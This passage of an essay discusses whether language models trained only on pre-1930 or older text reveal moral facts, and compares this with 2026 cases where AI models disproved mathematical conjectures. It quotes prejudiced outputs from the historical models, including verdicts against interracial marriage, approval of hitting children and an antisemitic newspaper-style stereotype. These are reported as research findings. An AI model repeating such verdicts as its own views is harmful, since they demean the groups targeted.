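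Luo and colleagues found a likely source for two of TypewriterLM's leaks. Their filter sometimes dated volumes of journals and other series by the year the series began, so modern volumes passed. An early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a recent volume of a congressional journal that started in 1789. Its answer included the claim that the act had expanded freedom of choice, so a favourable judgement seems to have leaked along with the fact.

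They also tested several models on 1,744 historical events. Even on a lenient standard, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6 per cent of the events after its cutoff, and talkie of at most 0.9 per cent. But TypewriterLM also knew only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff, so its training text may mention later events that it cannot recall. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts, because someone has to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them. For example, a model trained on text up to 1913 should not know about an act of 1964, but its tolerant remark about mixed marriages could come from a liberal writer of 1910 or from leaked text of 1970.

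Training a historical model to hold conversations can introduce modern values even if its original training data contains no modern text. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

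Claude rated talkie on how well it followed instructions rather than on its morals, but Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this training, a smaller version of talkie answered in lists, like a web article. If Claude also gave slightly higher ratings to more egalitarian answers, the chat model would seem ahead of its time for a reason unrelated to moral facts. A test of moral verdicts should therefore include the base model, which has not had this training.

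Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer in TypewriterLM's conversation training to use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But a modern model helped select the examples, so present-day preferences may have influenced which old passages TypewriterLM learned to imitate.

### Talkie's verdicts

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model. To test whether contact with a model from the past changes how people see the past, they had 240 people each predict one model's verdicts and talk with it. People who did this with talkie came away with a lower opinion of the morals of a century ago.

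The researchers took their 12 items from old opinion surveys. A Gallup question of 1936, for example, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers turned it into an unfinished sentence, which each model completed with a verdict and a reason. The other items concern:

- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations and marriage between people of different races
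- the death penalty and the physical punishment of children
- women in high political office, openly homosexual teachers and police permits for buying guns.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie answered that the death penalty for murder is justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and that hitting a misbehaving child is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse". It also answered that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful" because differences of race are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

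The ten-out-of-twelve figure does not estimate how often the two models disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics and took four of the items from a survey whose questions they had first ranked by how far public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial completions, so the researchers made it choose between two options. They sampled each model 25 times per item and usually kept a completion that matched the majority. For euthanasia and physical punishment, the samples included answers on both sides.

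The evidence that talkie's verdicts match what people thought is weaker than the three completions suggest. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on the eight items from Gallup with the oldest available poll for each, and five matched. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls 36 per cent of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after talkie's cutoff.

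It is also unclear how much Claude influenced the verdicts, because the paper describes talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another.

Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie as a person from 1930. They describe it as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and note that surviving text over-represents literate people with connections to institutions. Talkie's answer about mixed marriages is therefore weak evidence of what most people in 1930 thought of them, and even weaker evidence of what the couples thought.

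### Antisemitism in the Polish models

When Kocur gave the Polish models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger ones continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The 349-million model imitated a demographic report and invented its statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 Jews in the whole province a few lines later.

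The phrase makes such text more likely, so Kocur also tried 2,577 prompts that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model named such a group in 12.4 per cent of its continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. At that rate, a little over 1 per cent of all continuations would be prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

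Kocur also used five modern language models to judge the continuations by the same written criterion, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. So modern models may not reliably judge how the moral outlook of historical models differs from ours.

### Comparing whole periods

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic comparison of values by period. The researchers trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. The questions are grouped into 19 dimensions, which cover choices between moral rules, the weight given to concerns such as fairness, and broader views of the world.

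However, all 18 models are versions of Llama 3 with further training on old text. Llama 3's original training included a vast amount of modern writing, so the thirteenth-century version's verdicts may partly reflect modern views.

One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict later values from earlier ones. The score measures how closely a model's values resemble those of the century models, with more weight on later centuries, and the researchers call it a measure of progress. This treats later values as better, which is plausible for the abolition of slavery. But someone in 1900 could have used the same score to show that the values of 1900 were the best so far. A high score is good evidence that a method can predict how moral practice changes, but whether the change is an improvement is a separate moral judgement.

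An earlier study, *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020), measured moral language rather than verdicts, using word embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999. Averaged over the decades, simple classifiers were about 83 per cent accurate at detecting whether a word was morally relevant and about 90 per cent accurate at detecting whether it was morally positive or negative. They sorted words into ten finer categories with up to 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

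Scores this high would be unlikely unless many moral words had kept their associations for two centuries. A realist might take this stability as a sign that the words refer to something constant, but "cruel" could remain a term of condemnation for 200 years while people disagreed about whether it is cruel to hit a child.

No study has yet trained matching moral probes on talkie and its twin, using acts that people judged the same way in both periods, and then tested the probes on acts that people judged differently in each. If the probe on talkie classified mixed marriages as wrong and the probe on the twin did not, the models would differ in their representations as well as in their outputs.

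### Errors about morality and errors about the world

Models' moral verdicts change when the training text changes, but this doesn't show that there are no moral facts, because their answers to factual questions change too. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model gives the date as 1896 and describes a collapsing building that killed a crown prince, although the wall fell in 1989.

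Models trained only on old text make errors about the future, and they should make errors about science in the same way. Many physicists before 1913 believed that light travels through an aether, so a model trained on their books will probably describe the aether as real. The published evaluations focus on missing knowledge and do not test systematically for such mistakes, though this would be easy to do. A model's errors about marriage would not show that there are no facts about what is wrong, just as its errors about light would not show that there are no facts about light.

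This comparison rebuts an argument against moral facts, but it does not show that any exist. Yakura and colleagues rejected a Gallup question about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because a change in the answers would reflect medical research rather than morality. We can't explain why opinion about smoking changed without mentioning that smokers really did get cancer more often. Our explanation of why opinion about married women's work changed might mention wars, contraception, campaigns and the demand for labour. The question, which Harman raised about the burning cat, is whether we must also say that the old opinion was mistaken.

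Many moral errors are partly factual. Talkie's argument against mixed marriages is a claim about how they turn out, and its argument for hitting children is a prediction about how the children will behave. The verdict about married women taking jobs may depend on circumstances. In 1936, when unemployment was high, many people believed that a wife who took a job was keeping it from a family with no other income.

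Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement is factual by correcting the facts without supplying modern moral opinions. Suppose talkie and its twin disagree about 40 acts, and in 25 cases talkie's reason includes a false claim about the world. When the researchers put the correct information in the prompt, talkie's verdict changes in 15 of those 25 cases. At least 15 of the 40 disagreements would have depended on facts about S. The other 25 would be more likely to be moral disagreements, though some might rest on false beliefs that talkie had not mentioned.

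Reading the models' reasons would not be enough to show why they reached their verdicts, because in Yakura and colleagues' procedure each model gave its verdict first and its reason in a separate step. The reason may have had no influence on the verdict, just as people sometimes justify a prejudice with the first claim that comes to mind.

### Argument and reflection without later text

A more telling experiment would ask whether a historical model moves towards later moral views when it has only arguments and time to reflect. It could run as follows:

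1. Choose questions on which opinion at the model's cutoff differs from opinion today, and sample the model's verdicts many times.
2. Have the model write out considerations on both sides, criticise them, and give its verdict again.
3. In separate runs, give it arguments for the later view, equally skilful arguments against it, or irrelevant text of the same length, all written before the cutoff.
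4. Compare how often each treatment changes the verdict, and in which direction.

Step 3 is necessary because a model may agree with whatever it has just read. Suppose a model gives the later view on 10 of 100 questions before reading arguments for that view, and on 60 afterwards. This increase would be unimpressive if equally skilful arguments could also make the model accept 50 of 100 views that hardly anyone has ever held.

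Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but participants in Yakura and colleagues' study did something close to part of it. In free conversation, they often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups unequally. The paper does not report whether talkie changed its judgments in response.

Even if a model moved towards present-day views, it might only be extending ideas from its corpus. Slavery would be a poor test for any of the historical models in the table. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s and the United States in 1865, so their training text includes both the abolitionists' arguments and the outcome. An earlier cutoff would leave much less text, because most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from the nineteenth century. Feminist arguments were also widely available by 1913, so if a model's answers shifted towards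 favouring women in high office, the view could have come from John Stuart Mill.

Reforms that people later rejected would be a useful control. In 1913 many educated people supported eugenics, including the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit, and many campaigned for a ban on alcohol. Both causes had organised movements and confident advocates, as votes for women did. If reflection moved a model towards all three, it would probably be reproducing the views of reformers of the time. If it moved the model towards votes for women and away from eugenics, a general preference for reform could not explain the result. But opponents of eugenics had also published their arguments by then, so the model could still be repeating those.

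A harder test would use views that almost nobody had defended in print. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, since it harms nobody. He never published it, and the full text appeared only in 1978. But his general principle that we should judge acts by the happiness and suffering they cause was in print throughout the nineteenth century. If talkie derived his conclusion from this principle, it would have reached a view that few writers in its training data had expressed in public.

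That would still extend an idea in the corpus, but extending an idea can also be a way of discovering something. Bentham, too, was extending his own principle. If the principle is true and he applied it correctly, a realist can say that he discovered a moral truth. Someone who denies that there are moral facts will accept every step and say only that he made his views more consistent. The model's record of its reasoning would look the same whether it had discovered a moral truth or only made its views more consistent.

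The dispute would then be about which principle to choose. A model that endorses equality but judges some groups as inferior could resolve the conflict by extending equality to those groups or by giving up equality as a principle, and people did both over slavery. We could compare the model's choice with those of the writers in its corpus. Suppose that 30 per cent of the writers who discussed the conflict extended equality to those groups, whereas the model does so in 80 per cent of runs. The model would not simply be copying the majority, but it might have found only the view that best fits everything else it had read.

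Models with different starting points would provide stronger evidence. If a Polish model, a model trained on Chinese texts and talkie all moved towards the same views after reflection, shared source texts would be a less likely explanation. Yakura and colleagues propose a related experiment in which two copies of talkie continue training towards 1950, one on a record that includes the Second World War and the other on a constructed record without it. If both copies came to reject racial discrimination, the change would not depend on having read about the war. But as with the two communities of Moral Twin Earth, agreement after reflection would not by itself show that the shared view was correct.

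We would learn little if a model trained only on old text kept its moral views when given arguments against them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that ending slavery took resistance as well as argument. If she is right, a model given only arguments lacks something that changed people's minds, even if the arguments were sound. A critic in an online discussion of her work *Moral bias and corrective practices* objects that she draws this conclusion from one country's history.

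Chat training could also make a model less likely to question taboos. The essay *Token and taboo* points out that moral progress may require people to question them, as anyone defending interracial relationships in America in 1850 had to. It raises the worry that training models to be harmless by current standards makes them worse at this. Similarly, a historical model whose chat training used etiquette manuals might be less likely to question the taboos of its period.

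Present historical models probably reason too poorly for a fair test. On a set of hard school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 28 per cent correctly and talkie's base model 36 per cent, while guessing would get about 25 per cent. Historical models trained by Levine and colleagues were shown examples of computer programs, but could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

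Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a scientific version of the experiment, which would test whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would have read that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and researchers could check whether its new theory gave the right figure. They could also check its prediction of how far the sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919. If the model instead proposed a new view of marriage or punishment, researchers could compare it only with moral judgements, including their own, which would come from a culture shaped by the later text that the model had not read.

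## Mathematics as a comparison: when models went beyond what experts believed

Nobody can test a theorem by observation, the way astronomers can test a new theory of gravity. Mathematical truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise, and on the usual view they cause nothing. Many moral realists think basic moral principles are also necessary and cause nothing.

That isn't enough to keep a model from going beyond human opinion, because models have corrected mathematicians. A perfect predictor of what mathematicians believed in April 2026 would have rated a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős as probably true. In May a model disproved it, and in July another model helped to refute a conjecture that had been open since 1939.

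### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs. A 10 by 10 square grid gives 180 if neighbouring points are one unit apart. Shrinking the grid until a knight's move in chess (two steps one way and one step across) has length one raises the count to 288. Erdős used this method on large grids, choosing a distance that occurs in as many directions as possible, and got about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, where c is a constant.

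As n grows, c/ln ln n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that every other arrangement is limited in the same way, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, however small, all large enough sets of n points have fewer than n^(1 + ε) pairs.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians describe what experts had thought about the conjecture. Noga Alon calls it the common belief, and thinks everyone in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem at some point. W. T. Gowers had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into looking for a proof. Not everyone shared the belief, since Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample, though he made no progress.

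On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ above zero. We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with more complicated number systems, which supply many more differences of length one. The mathematicians' simplified version gives an explicit δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and any fixed δ above zero contradicts the conjecture. Will Sawin later raised δ to 0.014114, as Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

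OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory but had little experience with the problem, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced. Computers have also checked it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. This version assumes only two earlier theorems, and a second, independent version relies on the same two.

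### Three points sent to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region there. If it isn't zero, the map sends different points near there to different places. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so no two points end up in the same place.

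The evidence about expert opinion is weaker here. Human Progress' *AI helps disprove 87 year old mathematical conjecture* reproduces a New Scientist report that academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, but people can try to prove something without being confident it is true.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

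(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the three numbers are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends both points, as well as (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

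The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but would have been very hard to find by brute force. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them vanish, although a general polynomial of the counterexample's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Proof-checking programs confirmed the result within a day or so. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle and mention a separate check in Lean. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, then rebuilt essentially the same map by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He started from the fact that the map's third output factorises as x(2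 − 3xy − x²z), which cannot happen in a map that another polynomial map reverses. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended the result to every higher dimension. The two-variable case is still open.

### What a check adds to prediction

A few days after the announcement, John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. This matched the older human record, which a model that only predicts text would be expected to repeat.

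The counterexample also contradicted that record, but anyone who doubted it could check the calculation. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that the answer could be checked for correctness, but that it would be nice to be able to tell a story about it (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). So mathematicians knew that the conjecture was false before they had a good explanation of why.

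A check also makes it useful to generate many answers, even if most are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs and 10 are correct. A careful reader who accepts all 10 and is fooled by 5 per cent of the others will accept about 60, of which only one in six is correct. A program that rejects every invalid step will accept only the 10. In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

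After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This pushes the model towards the truth even where most writers are mistaken. Rewarding human approval would also reinforce wrong arguments that people find convincing. OpenAI says its model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics, so we don't know how much training on checkable problems contributed to the May result.

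Both results show that a widely held belief conflicted with things mathematicians already accepted. Neither required the model to detect a mathematical fact through its effects. They correct mathematical practice by its own standards, just as the principle that nobody should suffer for another person's crime corrects the society that barred convicts' children from its schools. But that society could keep the ban by giving up the principle, whereas nobody would give up the arithmetic of fractions to save the Jacobian conjecture.

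### Looking for a moral counterpart

Counterexamples are common in ethics too. Harman's surgeon, who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one, is a counterexample to the principle that we should always prefer more survivors. But it works only for someone who judges that the surgeon must not operate, and a defender of the principle can say that he should. No one can deny in the same way that −13/16 + 9/16 is −1/4. So a search for inconsistency can show that the principle and the judgement conflict, but not which is mistaken.

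We could also write out a moral argument in full and have a program such as Lean check it. Suppose the premises are that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, that a certain way of raising pigs causes them great suffering, and that cheaper bacon is a small benefit. Lean could confirm that, if these premises are true, it is wrong to raise pigs this way to make bacon cheaper. It would list the premises as assumptions, just as it listed two theorems in the unit distance proof. Those theorems have their own proofs from axioms that number theorists share. The first moral premise has no such proof, and someone who dislikes the conclusion can reject it.

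Agreement after reflection is an unreliable substitute for such a check, though it is the most tempting one because mathematicians quickly agreed about both results. They agreed because each could run the check separately, and a sceptic who checked alone would have reached the same answer. When people agree on a moral question after long discussion, the cause may be a good argument, a shared upbringing or a persuasive speaker. Developers who rewarded a model whenever reflective people came to agree with it would be like the careful reader with 1,000 proofs, except that they could not later use a program to find out how often they had been fooled.

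A moral verdict without a reason would also be of little use. Mathematicians could accept an unexplained map because the calculations were correct. If a model produced the verdict that keeping promises is wrong, without an argument we could assess, we would have nothing to check.

### How anyone could know about facts that cause nothing

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked in 1973 how we could know anything about numbers if numbers have no effect on us. His argument assumed that knowledge requires a causal connection to the thing known, an idea many philosophers have since dropped. Hartry Field restated the problem without that assumption. If mathematicians' beliefs are mostly true, and the truths do not depend on what mathematicians think, a realist should be able to explain why their beliefs match the truths.

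This Benacerraf–Field problem resembles Harman's argument that moral facts do not explain moral judgements, and realists have used the resemblance to defend their view. Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* describes this as the "companions in innocence" argument, in which realists claim that moral and mathematical knowledge face equally serious worries. They conclude that if we keep believing in mathematical facts despite the problem, we shouldn't reject moral facts because of it.

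Proofs solve part of the problem, because whatever follows from true axioms is also true, and people or machines can reliably check what follows. But this does not explain how anyone came to accept true axioms. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue in *Intuition and Observation* that axioms differ from scientific laws because scientists nearly all agree about the observations a law has to fit, whereas mathematicians openly disagree about the intuitions that support axioms. They think mathematics is more like philosophy in this respect.

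Justin Clarke-Doane has developed the comparison with morality in most detail. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), he argues that there is no good epistemic reason to be a realist about mathematics and an anti-realist about morality. Paul Horwich objects that our best scientific explanations use mathematics, which gives us a reason to believe it that we lack for ethics. Clarke-Doane answers that this justifies believing only the mathematics that describes physical things, and that modern physics gives no clear way to separate physical things from mathematical ones. Whoever is right, usefulness to science played no part in checking the two results of 2026.

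The definition of tracking does not fit necessary truths well, because we cannot sensibly ask what people would have believed if the Jacobian conjecture had been true. In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane therefore asks whether our beliefs could easily have been false. The truths could not have been different, but we could easily have accepted different axioms, just as we could easily have grown up with different moral principles.

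### Many geometries, but only one action

Clarke-Doane's answer for mathematics is pluralism, and geometry is the simplest example. In Euclid's geometry, two lines that lean towards each other always meet if we extend them far enough, but in hyperbolic geometry they may not. Each system is consistent if the other is, and mathematicians no longer ask which is true of lines as such. Each is true of its own kind of line, Euclidean or hyperbolic. Which geometry describes physical space is a separate question.

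Pluralists about sets think there are many kinds of set-like object. If so, people who had accepted different answers to the disputed axioms would have been right about a different kind. That would explain why we are right, since we could hardly have gone wrong. Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic, because there is a fact about whether a computer searching for a contradiction in given axioms would ever find one. The Jacobian counterexample needs only fractions, so nobody can use pluralism to avoid it.

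Suppose pluralism is also true of morality, so that we ought to kill one person to save five and we ought* not to, where "ought*" is a rival notion as legitimate as ours. Community C of Moral Twin Earth could use one notion and community D the other. Neither would be mistaken, and a good model of either community's moral practice could represent real moral facts.

That solves the problem of knowledge, but someone who could kill the one person still has to decide whether to do it. Clarke-Doane argues that the moral facts do not settle this. Suppose we know that we ought to kill the one, and then learn that we ought* not to. We can still sensibly wonder whether to do what we ought or what we ought* to do. If the first fact had settled the question, learning the second should not have reopened it. This problem doesn't arise in geometry, where we can study both kinds of line, whereas we can't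 both kill someone and spare them. Clarke-Doane concludes that what to do is not a question of fact.

Sarah McGrath objects that there may be no rival notions like "ought*", and that some facts do settle questions like this, since knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that the argument works without rivals, because we can still ask whether to let facts about goodness guide us. If a child is drowning and we can help, we should help without first checking whether helping has the property of being good. I find this less convincing than the argument from rivals, because a realist can answer that the child's danger makes helping right, so anyone who responds to the danger is already responding to the moral facts.

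Eklund, in *The Normative Pluriverse*, criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge and offers a different version. Clarke-Doane quotes a draft in which Eklund imagines that a powerful group introduced the word "right" for whatever served its interests. There would then be facts about what is "right", and a model trained on that society's writings could report them without error, but the model's readers would have no reason to act on them.

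A realist can reject moral pluralism and insist that only one "ought" has authority over what we do, which is what many realists mean by a moral fact. But then the original problem returns, because we could easily have learned a different notion of "ought" and been mistaken.

### Errors that moral argument has found

Realists can reply that this underestimates ethics, since moral arguments have exposed errors that nearly everyone had made. For centuries European courts tortured suspects to find out whether they were guilty. In 1764 Cesare Beccaria argued that torture acquits strong criminals and convicts weak innocent people. Anyone can check this argument by thinking it through, without asking what other people believe. It shows that judges who accepted torture were wrong by their own standard, that courts should punish the guilty and not the weak.

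Beccaria corrected a belief about means and left the aim unchanged, as a sceptic will point out, but the mathematical results also left the axioms unchanged. In both cases an argument started from something people would not give up and refuted something they had believed.

Some moral arguments come even closer to mathematics. In the 1980s the philosopher Derek Parfit found a conflict in common beliefs about populations. If 100 people each have a life worth 10 on some scale of how well a life goes, adding 100 more people with lives worth 4 harms nobody, so the larger population seems no worse. Giving all 200 people lives worth 8 would then be an improvement, because the total, the average and equality all increase. So 200 people at 8 are no worse than 100 people at 10. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which must be no worse than the original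 100 people. Most people accept each step but reject this conclusion.

If there are moral facts about populations, at least one of those beliefs is false. Hardly anyone had noticed the conflict before. Philosophers have since proved more general theorems of this kind, and a program could check their proofs just as Lean checked the unit distance proof. A model trained to search for such conflicts might find many that philosophers have missed, and people could confirm them without trusting the model's moral judgement.

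But philosophers still disagree about which belief Parfit's argument refutes. Some accept the conclusion about the vast population, some deny that adding the extra people is harmless, and others deny that "no worse than" carries over from one step to the next. In July, mathematicians had to give up the Jacobian conjecture because every alternative was absurd. Beccaria's readers had little more choice, since few of them would have said that courts should punish people for being weak. But many people would reject the premise about great suffering and small benefits once they saw what it implied about eating bacon.
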